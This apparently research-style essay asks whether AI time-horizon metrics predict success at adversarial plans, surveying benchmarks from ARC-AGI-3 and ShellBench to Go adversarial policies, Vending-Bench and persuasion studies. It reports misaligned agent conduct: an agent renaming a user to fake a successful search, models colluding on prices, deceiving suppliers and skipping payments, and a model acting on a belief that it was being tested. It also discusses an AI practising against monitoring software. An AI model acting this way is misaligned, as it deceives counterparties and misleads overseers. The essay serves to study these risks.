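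Even within software, a task's length can be a poor guide to its difficulty for a model. SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of about 1,400 freelance programming jobs with their real prices, which total over a million dollars. A job's price should roughly reflect the hours an engineer needs. But OpenAI observed that price did not correlate with a model's success rate, and the METR post's author says he still doesn't know why. Clients may set prices by urgency or by what the work is worth to them, which would make price a poor measure of time. The other possibility, which is more troubling for METR, is that human time predicts success much less well in some collections of real jobs than in METR's suite.

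### When a person reads the code

All of these comparisons rely on automatic scoring, including those on the messier tasks. METR has also asked people to judge code that had passed automated tests. In August 2025 it reported that an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet had attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the projects' tests 38% of the time. METR judged none of the agent's solutions ready to merge into the projects. They had gaps in testing and documentation, poor formatting, or code that others would find hard to maintain.

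In 2026 METR repeated the comparison on a larger scale. Maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed newer agents' solutions that the benchmark had counted as correct, and they would not have merged about half of them.

If reviewers rejected half of the code that passed the tests at every task length, no agent could score above 50% by the reviewers' standard, so its 50% horizon would effectively be zero, however long it was by the tests. The real rejection rate surely varies with the task, and an agent that received the reviewers' comments could often fix its code. Still, a horizon clearly depends on who decides what counts as success, as well as on whose completion time is used to measure the task's length.

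The rejections matter less for dangerous plans than for employment. A maintainer wants code that colleagues can understand and extend for years, but an intruder's program only has to work once, so untidy, undocumented code may be good enough. Errors that the tests missed still matter, because a plan with only one attempt leaves no chance to report and fix them. Estimating how much of the gap applies to such plans would require separating rejections for style from rejections for faults in what the code does.

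A code reviewer is also a very mild opponent. The reviewer can refuse the work but, unlike a board resisting a bid, explains the refusal and hopes the next version will be better. If agents lose half of their apparent successes to a cooperative reviewer, they would probably lose at least as many to a hostile one, but these studies can't show how many more.

### The November 2026 update

METR's latest measurements include more work that a program can't score. Kinniment and colleagues evaluated public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. They still measure difficulty by how long tasks take humans, and the exponential growth continues on tasks with automatic scoring. Other measurements also show improvement. For example, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23% to 46% between March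 and October.

Estimated times are a problem again for the longer tasks in the new suite, because checking an estimate means paying someone to do the task, and long tasks cost the most. A horizon of a working week is therefore only as accurate as the estimate that a given task takes a week.

The update also includes tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America describes two of them, drawing on MIT Technology Review's coverage. In the first, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the second, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

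The press account gives neither the number of designs nor the margin between models and people, so it is hard to tell near misses from hopeless failures. If METR had scored 20 designs, a model that produces a useful one 10% of the time would still have had a 12% chance of producing none. METR's staff also design evaluations for a living, so they are demanding judges of this task. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. He added that a fuller understanding needs much more work.

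The results nevertheless show a limit of the earlier comparison between messy and tidy tasks, which is that a program scored both halves of that suite. Companies train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a program can recognise success. Both halves could have improved at the same pace because both contained work that such training helps with. Progress on judgment could have been much slower, and the comparison would not have shown it. The November results are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it, because a low score at one date gives no growth rate. To measure one, METR would have to repeat the judgment tasks on later models.

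Weak judgment would also limit how much an agent gains from trying many times. An agent can write ten versions of a program, run the tests and keep the one that passes, but it has to choose among ten plans for a hostile bid before trying any of them. If one of the ten is good and the agent can't tell which, it has a 10% chance of choosing that one, no better than if it had written a single plan. The two judgment tasks test the abilities it would need, producing something good and recognising it, though neither includes an opponent who would try to make a bad plan look attractive.

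AI systems with poor judgment can still have large effects when people supply the judgment. Earlier in November, according to Newsroom America, a heavily redacted METR study suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Researchers there can choose the direction, discard bad ideas and leave agents the work that can be checked. An AI system working against those researchers would have to make such choices itself, or get people to make them without realising what they were helping with.

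## Experiments with hidden information and underspecified goals

Such choices depend on facts an agent doesn't have when it starts. A bidder for a company has to find out who owns the shares, agree with its own directors on a maximum price, and decide whether to believe a press report of a rival offer. These tasks require exploring an unfamiliar environment, asking or inferring what somebody wants, and judging whether a source is current and accurate. METR's messiness score gives one point for any kind of information seeking, but experiments that test these skills separately have produced very different results.

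### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) is a set of 135 small video games, each played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, select a cell or undo the last move. Nothing changes between moves. Nobody tells the player what the keys do, what the rules are or what counts as winning. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

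The designers did not want luck or memorization to help models solve the games. They required every level except the introductory ones to stay unsolved through a million random moves. Memorization is harder to rule out. When the Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on an earlier ARC benchmark, the model used the benchmark's number code for colours although the prompt never mentioned it, so the benchmark was probably in its training data. The Foundation therefore keeps 110 of the new games private and designed them to be unlike the public ones.

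The score rewards finding things out in few moves. A completed level earns

(min(1.15, h/a))²

where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is roughly the median number among people who completed the level. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the person earns 25%. The test stops an agent at five times the human number, so a completed level earns at least 4% and an unfinished one earns nothing. In a game with five levels, the last counts five times as much as the first, and the total score is the average over all games. A total of 62.7% could come from an agent that finishes every level with 26% more actions than the human baseline. It could also come from one that matches the baseline on most of the first four levels and never finishes the fifth.

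The Foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two of ten people finished each game. OpenAI estimated from the gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

In March 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the 55 private games that the Foundation uses to rank commercial models. An agent would score about the same if it completed only the easy first level of four games, at human efficiency. METR estimated this model's software horizon at about 12 hours, and the designers intended people to be able to finish each game in about 20 minutes. A logistic curve with a slope of 1 and a 12-hour horizon predicts 97% success on 20-minute tasks. The ARC score isn't a success rate, but that can't explain a gap this large. The model's long software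 horizon did not mean it could do every kind of short task, though part of the failure came from how the test handled its memory.

### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

OpenAI looked into this after its GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and kept only its moves and the brief notes in its replies. Once this record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped its oldest part. The model therefore had to work out the game again before each move, without the reasoning behind its earlier moves.

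OpenAI then turned on two settings it uses in its own products. One retains the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but the ARC Prize Foundation later found an even larger effect in its own tests of GPT-6 Astra.

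ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses on the private games. The Standard harness leaves the model to decide what to write down for later. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features that the model's developer built for it. Both runs vary the reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it answers:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
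|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra hardly needed private reasoning when its memory was intact. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that it scored 34 points higher on the adapter with no reasoning than on the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. Oddly, no reasoning also beat low reasoning on the Standard harness, possibly because a model with no private reasoning does its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

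OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3" at 99.9%. The Next Web found that press coverage, including its own, had compared this figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores come from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, the best score rose from 0.50% in March to 62.7% in September. Some of that rise may reflect better note-taking rather than better exploration. ARC Prize reports that Astra invented a compact shorthand for objects, rules and unfinished plans that was more precise than other models' notes.

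The right harness depends on whether an evaluator wants to show that a model can carry out a plan or that it can't. Showing that it can't requires a harness at least as good as any the agent might obtain. The Standard harness clearly isn't that good, and its low scores were partly due to what the model was unable to remember. The 99.9% result is evidence that a model can carry out a plan only where the agent will have such memory, as agents in commercial products already do.

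Not every gain from a harness carries over to other games, however. Before launch, the Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game but left it at 0.0% on a different one. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as evidence that handcrafted strategies are a poor measure of a model's ability in new situations. The memory settings differ from these harnesses because they contain nothing about games.

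The most telling result is that Astra, with the adapter and maximum effort, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions even after AI systems learned to finish the games. An agent that tried things at random until something worked could not have finished the levels in so few actions.

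Still, as ARC Prize stresses, these are deterministic games with fixed goals. Some contain guards and patrols, but these don't learn from the player. A wasted move usually makes the player only slightly less efficient. In a takeover, by contrast, a bidder who buys a few shares to see how the market reacts may alert the target's board.

### Asking somebody who knows

A game's goal is hidden but fixed, so a player can discover it by playing, whereas an agent can't discover a codebase owner's unwritten preferences by exploring the code. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) tests how agents handle missing information by removing details from the well-specified issues in SWE-bench Verified and letting the agent ask a user for them.

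*Ambig-SWE* separately tests whether an agent notices that information is missing, asks a question that targets it, and uses the answer. An ordinary success rate would not distinguish an agent that never notices the problem from one that asks a useless question, since both fail. The largest improvement from interaction was 74% relative to the same kind of task without it, which would raise a 20% success rate, for example, to about 35%. Even with interaction, *Ambig-SWE* found critical gaps in how models handle missing information.

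Some clarifying questions help much more than others. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studies only a single round of clarification in software work. It measures how much different types of information contribute to finishing the task, then uses the results to design training for asking better questions. Models may soon get better at asking questions in software, because the tests at the end show whether an answer helped.

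In these experiments the user wants the agent to succeed, so the agent can ask questions without alerting an opponent. In an adversarial plan, a question can reveal what the agent intends. A bidder who asks a large shareholder what price she would accept, for example, tells her that a bid may be coming. The experiments also assume that someone knows the missing part of the goal. That assumption fits a person using an agent for a harmful plan, but an AI system pursuing its own plan would have nobody to ask and would have to decide for itself what counts as success.

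At work, an agent may also have to find out whom to ask. TheAgentCompany, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University and other institutions, simulates a small software firm. According to PYMNTS's *Are AI Agents Ready to Take Over Human Work?*, it has 175 tasks in software, project management, finance and human resources, and 17 simulated colleagues whom the agent can message. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest early on, at 24%. Xataka's *Tenemos un gran problema con los agentes de IA* reported that Claude Sonnet 4 had reached 33.1% by mid-2025. Newer models have long since replaced both.

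The scores are poor evidence about information seeking, because agents also failed for mundane reasons, such as a pop-up window they couldn't close. One of the failures is more informative. An agent couldn't find the person it needed to consult on the firm's chat system, so it renamed another user to match, which made it look as if the search had succeeded.

Customer service is a simpler setting for the same problem, since the customer knows what is wrong and the agent has to find out. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) describes how τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench grade an agent working under a written policy. A program compares the final database with the correct one. This grading is objective, but it can't distinguish an agent that asked the right question from one that guessed well. *Ambig-SWE* is more informative on that point.

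### Stale and conflicting records

ShellBench tests whether an agent can tell which of its sources to believe. The OpenClaw Foundation, which makes one of the harnesses in the comparison, released it on November 24, 2026, with Koc's *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (2026). Its 100 everyday tasks are based on more than ten million requests that users of AI assistants had agreed to share. An algorithm grouped similar requests, and developers built a realistic task from each scenario they received. A typical task comes with about 188 files, including emails, receipts, calendars, saved web pages and chat logs. Some of these files are out of date or contradict others.

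In one task, the user wants a restaurant that every guest at a dinner can reach, afford and eat at. A saved listing shows one restaurant as open that evening, but an email confirms that someone has booked the whole place. Another has a table free at the farther of its two branches. The agent has to choose a venue and name the files that support its choice on budget and timing.

Koc and colleagues ran 12 models in five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each task. One model didn't run in one of the harnesses, which left 59 pairs of model and harness and 53,100 attempts. A language model graded attempts at 90 of the tasks against lists of requirements, and an attempt passed only if it met every requirement.

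| Result | Average of all combinations | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| A single attempt passes | 44.4% | 62.5% |
| At least one of three passes | 61.2% | 75.1% |
| All three pass | 28.2% | 48.8% |

Astra passes about half the tasks every time, fails a quarter every time and has mixed results on the rest. Retrying would therefore help it on only about a quarter of the tasks. GPT-5 had a similar pattern of results on METR's tasks near its horizon.

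In the dinner task, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right venue, but only 152 passed. Of the rest, 331 failed only because the answer didn't name the required files, and they got the same grade as an answer recommending a closed restaurant. The failing grades therefore don't show that stale records fool agents half the time. A user might want the file names, but an agent carrying out its own plan only needs the right restaurant.

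Other failures were factual mistakes. In a task about reconciling freight bills, 214 of 531 answers (40.3%) recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. That money would presumably be hard to get back, so this error is closer to being irreversible than a missing file name is.

The requirements also cover safety, meaning that the agent must avoid harmful or prohibited steps. In a clinic task, for example, the agent may use a private calendar entry to choose an appointment but must not mention the entry in its reply. Overall, 15.7% of attempts failed at least one safety requirement. The rate was 9.4% for Astra and 24.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the worst of the 12. Of the attempts that met every correctness requirement, 9.9% still failed on safety.

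These rates probably overstate harm somewhat. Among the tasks chosen for public release, six of the ten safety requirements that agents failed most often also count silence as a failure. Under one of them, an agent that never mentions a child's school pickup fails just as it would for leaving the child stranded. When people checked a sample of the grading model's safety decisions, they agreed with 81 of its 84 passes but only 10 of its 17 fails. The grading model, GPT-6.1 Sol, is also one of the models being tested. In a separate check, it gave both a pass and a fail to six of 40 unchanged submissions. This inconsistency lowers the share of tasks that pass three times in a row.

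Harnesses mattered far less here than in ARC-AGI-3. Their average scores ranged only from 42.9% to 45.2%, and the choice of model accounted for 95.7% of the variation among the 11 models that ran in all five. That share is high partly because the models ranged from very weak to very strong, but even among the five best models, the choice of harness accounted for only 16.5% of the variation. All five harnesses are working products, whereas ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness deliberately leaves out the memory features that such products offer. The ARC result is therefore better evidence that missing memory lowers scores than that any change of harness can greatly change a model's performance.

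### Errors that nobody planted

METR observed in 2025 that agents tended to act on a guess and look for information only after the guess failed. That no longer describes the best model, Astra, in an unfamiliar game, where it learned the rules in fewer moves than most people. It also fits poorly with the dinner task, in which nearly all attempts took account of an email that contradicted the obvious listing. The freight bill results suggest that agents still act on records they haven't reconciled. Neither benchmark counts how often an agent guesses when it could have checked, so the evidence against METR's observation is indirect. The studies above also don't show that the newest models have stopped guessing when they could ask a person.

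A more serious limit of most of these tests is that nobody is trying to conceal the missing facts. The rules of an ARC game don't change to mislead the player. The user in *Ambig-SWE* will supply what the task description leaves out. ShellBench includes some phishing emails, but its old listings and obsolete exports are mostly ordinary leftover files, and there is a better record somewhere in the same collection.

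Handling hostile content can require a different skill. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, measures how often attackers can take control of an agent by hiding instructions in material it reads. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports success rates within 15 attacks that range from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia. Gemini 4 Carbon was among the most resistant, at 2.5%, but it failed a safety requirement in 20.6% of attempts on ShellBench, more than twice as often as Astra. A model can therefore be good at ignoring planted commands and still handle genuine records carelessly. Resisting a command also does not show that an agent would spot a false fact, and an opponent in a contested plan would more often supply false facts than commands.

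Concealment also changes how much an agent should trust its evidence. For example, two sources that are each right 80% of the time might both answer yes to a yes-or-no question with even odds. If their errors are independent, the chance that yes is correct rises to 94%. If one person wrote both, the second adds nothing and the chance stays at 80%, or lower if that person wants the reader to be wrong. An agent could complete the dinner task perfectly without considering who wrote its sources or why. An opponent who wanted the party to turn up at the closed restaurant would have left the old listing in place and deleted the email.

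## Experiments with opponents in games, markets and argument

An opponent can work out which mistake an agent is likely to make and cause it, for example by deleting the right email. Ordinary tests record only the mistakes that come up by chance. The clearest measurement of the difference comes from the board game Go, which the best computer programs play far better than any person.

### How a weak player beats a superhuman one

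KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an adversary, a second program trained solely to beat KataGo. The adversary practised against a copy of KataGo that did not learn from its defeats. It could obtain the KataGo network's evaluation of any position but could not see the network's weights. During a game, it could only place stones or pass.

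The first adversary played against a version of KataGo that chose its moves without looking ahead. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The adversary won 99.9% of its games, and its training used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing prematurely, and the adversary lost all 1,000 rematch games.

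They trained a second adversary against the repaired program, using about 14% of KataGo's training computation, and it found a different trick. It coaxes KataGo into building a large ring of stones, whose danger KataGo's network badly misjudges, and then captures the ring. The trick also worked on the original KataGo. Letting KataGo examine more positions before each move helped, but not enough:

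| Positions KataGo examines per move | Games played | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

When KataGo searches 4,096 positions per move, it is already much stronger than the best human players. Searching 10 million takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. For most of a game that it goes on to lose, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before its stones are captured.

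The adversary is nevertheless a poor Go player that loses to amateurs, which an ordinary rating system can't describe. A chess-style system gives each player a single number, R, and predicts that player A beats player B with probability

1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The adversary's 97.3% win rate against KataGo would put it about 620 Elo points above KataGo. The amateurs who beat the adversary would be rated higher still, although they have practically no chance against KataGo. Adding a single number for the opponent's strength to METR's formula would therefore probably not be enough to make it fit contested plans, because success can depend on whether one player happens to have found the other's particular weakness.

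This result is a problem for both of the inferences that people draw from horizons. An evaluator would have concluded from KataGo's record against everyone else that it couldn't lose to such a weak player, and from the adversary's record that the adversary couldn't beat KataGo. METR's premise that benchmark results are a rough upper bound on real-world ability resembles the second inference, so the Go result suggests that the bound can fail when a system has trained against one specific opponent.

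How often this happens outside Go probably depends on which side can practise against the other. The adversary needed a copy of KataGo and a great many games. An AI company can search copies of its own model for weaknesses, but an agent plotting against the company can't practise against its staff, though it might be able to practise against the monitoring software if it could obtain a copy.

One player can also learn from another's practice. A co-author of the Go study, an expert player, learned the trick from the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time without computer assistance. The adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had never practised against.

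### Defences that work until the attacker adapts

In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that a small share of games started with the ring attack already under way. This stopped the old adversary, which won none of 50 games against a later KataGo that examined only 32 positions per move. After the adversary was trained further, it won 47% of 400 games against the same network examining 4,096 positions per move.

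Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each:

| Defence | Against earlier adversaries | Against a new adversary (65,536 positions per move) |
|---|---|---|
| Practise from positions typical of the attack | Never loses to the original one | Loses 56% of games |
| Alternate nine times between training the adversary and training KataGo | Loses a few percent of games | Loses 42% |
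| Use a different type of neural network | Loses 2.5% to the original one, at 512 positions | Loses 78% |

Defending against a fixed attack was easy, but each defence failed against an attacker that could keep learning. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, and human players found them no harder to defend against than the original. The defences did make attacks harder. One new adversary won 81% of its games against the nine-round version when that version searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096.

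An evaluator who had tested these defences only against the old adversary would have judged each one successful. A benchmark opponent that never adapts therefore makes a task somewhat harder, but it can't show how an agent would fare against an opponent who studies the agent.

Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should instead be one of the easiest games in which to build a robust system, because the programs are so strong and the attacker has so few legal moves. A better reason for caution is that the victim program was frozen, so it could not learn from its losses. A person who had lost one ring of stones would watch for the next, and an agent that kept a record of its defeats might do the same. Tseng and colleagues suggested defences that update during the contest but did not test any.

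### Bluffing and alliances

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players command the European powers before the First World War. They negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, and they can break their promises. Go has no negotiation, and its players see the whole board. In 2022 Meta entered an AI system called Cicero in an online Diplomacy league. In 40 games with 82 people, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

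Cicero combined a language model with a separate program that predicted other players' moves and planned Cicero's own. Its result shows that an AI system can do well in a contest with hidden intentions and shifting alliances, although Meta built Cicero for a single game. Cicero also played anonymously, so its opponents had no particular reason to look for weaknesses that only a machine would have.

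Newer tests use general-purpose language models. Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data-science competitions, run Game Arena, which began with chess and added poker and Werewolf in February 2026. Kaggle's *Evaluating LLMs by finding werewolves* (2026) describes Werewolf as a contest between an uninformed majority of villagers and an informed minority of werewolves. The villagers have to identify the werewolves through discussion and voting, while the werewolves pretend to be villagers.

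Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in Werewolf when Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026) announced the new games. Google says they noticed when a player's votes contradicted that player's public claims and used this to win over teammates. The same two models also led the poker and chess rankings, according to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*. Google makes both models and helps run the contest, and all the companies involved have since released newer models.

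A model's place in these rankings depends on which opponents took part. For the chess ranking, Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* announced more than a hundred matches between every pair of models. That many matches measure a win rate to within about ten percentage points, which is enough to separate strong players from weak ones but not to reveal a KataGo-style weakness that no other model has trained to exploit.

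Even an exploiter that takes part in a ranking might go unnoticed. Suppose KataGo plays in a league against 19 ordinary programs and beats each of them 99% of the time. If the adversary joins, KataGo's average falls only to 94%. The adversary, which beats only KataGo, averages 5% and finishes last. Kaggle's Werewolf table uses a more elaborate rating than an average, but no rating can reflect an opponent that nobody has entered. The table also compares models only with one another, so a high rank doesn't show whether a model could deceive a skilled human player or catch one lying.

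### A simulated year in business

Commercial simulations have looser rules and last much longer. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent runs a vending machine. It reads and writes emails, searches for products, and checks its stock and bank balance. It instructs a second agent to do physical tasks, such as filling the machine or collecting cash. Every action moves the simulated clock forward.

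Andon Labs, the company behind the benchmark, later released a harder version, in which the agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. The additions include suppliers that act against the agent's interests, late or missing deliveries, and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the table in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* with an average final balance of $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, four times Astra's result, but this estimate isn't based on people playing the simulation.

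In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and compete for customers. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives results for the same three models with and without rivals:

| Model | Alone (average of six runs) | With two rivals (average of four games) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
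| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

All three models made less money with rivals present. The model that did best alone also did best in competition, and the other two finished within $200 of each other. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games, which is weak evidence by itself, because if the three models were equally good, one of them would win at least three of four games about a third of the time.

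The solo ranking does not always match results in the Arena. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 there, although Opus 4.7 led the solo table at the time. *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (Blockchain.News, 2026) reports this result by relaying a post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which made GPT-5.5.

Three machines at one location share the same customers, so each would probably earn less even if its rivals never changed a price. The fall in income therefore doesn't measure how much harder an intelligent opponent makes the task. To separate the two effects, Andon Labs could run each model against machines that follow a fixed pricing rule, then against other models, and compare the balances.

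The models' behaviour shows more directly that they respond to one another. In an earlier Arena game, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could email each other under pseudonyms. They started coordinating prices once they learned their vending machines would compete on a busy street in San Francisco. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it.

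The three models tested in September did not collude, but Andon Labs found that all of them deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misrepresented terms it had already agreed to. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of concealing duplicate shipments. Such tactics would be relevant to an adversarial plan, but the score here is only a bank balance, so deception lowers it only by reducing the agent's income. These tactics may work less well on real suppliers, who can sue or warn other firms.

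Suspicion can also lose a model money. Claude Fable 5.2 finished only twelfth in Vending-Bench 2, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The model spent the simulated year suspecting that it was in a test, and recalled details of the benchmark from the published paper. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. Its orders were too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and it bargained weakly. Some of its suspicions were correct, since the benchmark does include dishonest suppliers and ones that go bankrupt.

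An evaluator therefore can't easily tell whether Fable 5.2 lacks business skill or did badly because it thought the business was fake. A co-founder of Andon Labs raised the same problem in a talk whose slides AI Engineer (2026) published. In one example, Claude Fable 5 cited its customers being simulated as a reason to skip a payment. The co-founder proposed more realistic simulations or real-world tests. If a model suspects it is being tested, a low score is weak evidence that it couldn't carry out a dangerous plan.

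Some models run a simulated business poorly even without competitors. In *AutoVend* (2026), one agent manages 20 vending machines supplied from a shared warehouse. Demand differs between sites such as factories, housing estates and offices, and stock earns nothing until it reaches the right machine. Four of the five models tested did worse than a simple program that restocks by fixed rules. Poor stock management may therefore partly explain why models do badly against competitors in such simulations.

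### Persuading strangers

A hostile bidder also has to change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured this skill separately, in four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The researchers, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, published the study as a preprint in June and have since revised it.

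In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, then chatted by text with either an AI system or a human persuader. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Participants then rated the proposal again, and the researchers compared their answers with those of people who had chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics. The AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points. The human results were:

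| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them trained for another eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI system that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, a gain that could be due to chance, and was still 4.1 points below that of the AI systems in the same experiment.

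The AI systems' advantage disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues limited the systems' replies to about the debaters' speed and length. Normally the systems replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Under the limits, the systems were about as persuasive as the coached debaters (difference 0.0 points, 95% CI −1.7 to 1.6), and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false.

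This suggests a defence, since whoever controls the channel can limit the length and speed of messages. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. Debaters who could paste prepared paragraphs might have closed part of the fivefold gap in length, but probably not all of it.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

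In September 2026, the researchers contacted participants again, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. This may matter little for an adversarial plan, because some decisions can't be reversed once the effect fades, such as a shareholder's acceptance of an offer for their shares.

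However, none of the participants was an opponent. They lost nothing by changing their minds, and no rival argued the other side in the same conversation. A shareholder in a contested bid also hears from the board, which may use the same AI system. Hackenburg and colleagues also caution that a stranger may find it harder to persuade people who already trust someone else, or who have more than £1 at stake. Their experiments show that AI systems are more persuasive than the experts they tested, and a contested plan may require that skill.

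Time horizons are a poor way to detect a skill like this. Under pass-or-fail scoring, a system that does a 14-minute task far better than any expert gets the same credit as one that barely passes. Horizons also don't measure the system's speed, which was the source of the advantage here.

### Rules, winners and horizons

None of these studies compares its results with the models' time horizons, but Vending-Bench allows a crude comparison. In February 2026 Futurism reported a balance of about $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR puts at 12 hours. Astra, with a reported horizon of about a working week, made nearly twice as much. Newer models do better on most tests, though, so balances and horizons would tend to rise together even if neither depended on the other. The rise also isn't consistent, since Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5. The simulated year can't be used as a task length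 because it counts simulated days, not hours of skilled human work.

A proper test would take a dozen models with known task horizons and give each the same task three times, once with no opponent, once against an opponent that follows a fixed rule, and once against an opponent that has practised against that model. If horizons predicted success equally well in all three conditions, they would be far better evidence about adversarial plans than they are now. The Go results suggest that horizons would predict success less well against the practised opponent.

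A fair objection is that games and simulations have fixed rules and a clear winner. In a hostile takeover, the target company's board can ask a court to block the bid, issue new shares or find a friendlier buyer, and Go has no equivalent of these moves. Even Vending-Bench, which is much less restricted, measures success by a single bank balance. Winning in such settings does not show that an agent could decide what to aim for or cope when somebody changes the rules.

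These experiments are also useful because the games are simple. If an agent failed at a real takeover bid, it would be hard to tell whether the opposition, the vague goal or the missing information was the cause. In Go the goal is clear and both players see the whole board, so the adversary can only win by exploiting its opponent. Software benchmarks have no opponent. A win under fixed rules is limited evidence of how an agent would do in the open world, but the rules do much less to excuse a loss, because KataGo lost to an adversary that could only make legal moves.

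## Cyber ranges and the missing defender

Computer security is the only field where researchers have published both time horizons and the results of attacks that someone was trying to stop. Few studies include both, so the comparison has to draw on several. Most of the evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models.

### Horizons for hacking tasks

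AISI calculates horizons much as METR does, but from tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. It timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports horizons at 80% reliability. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes.

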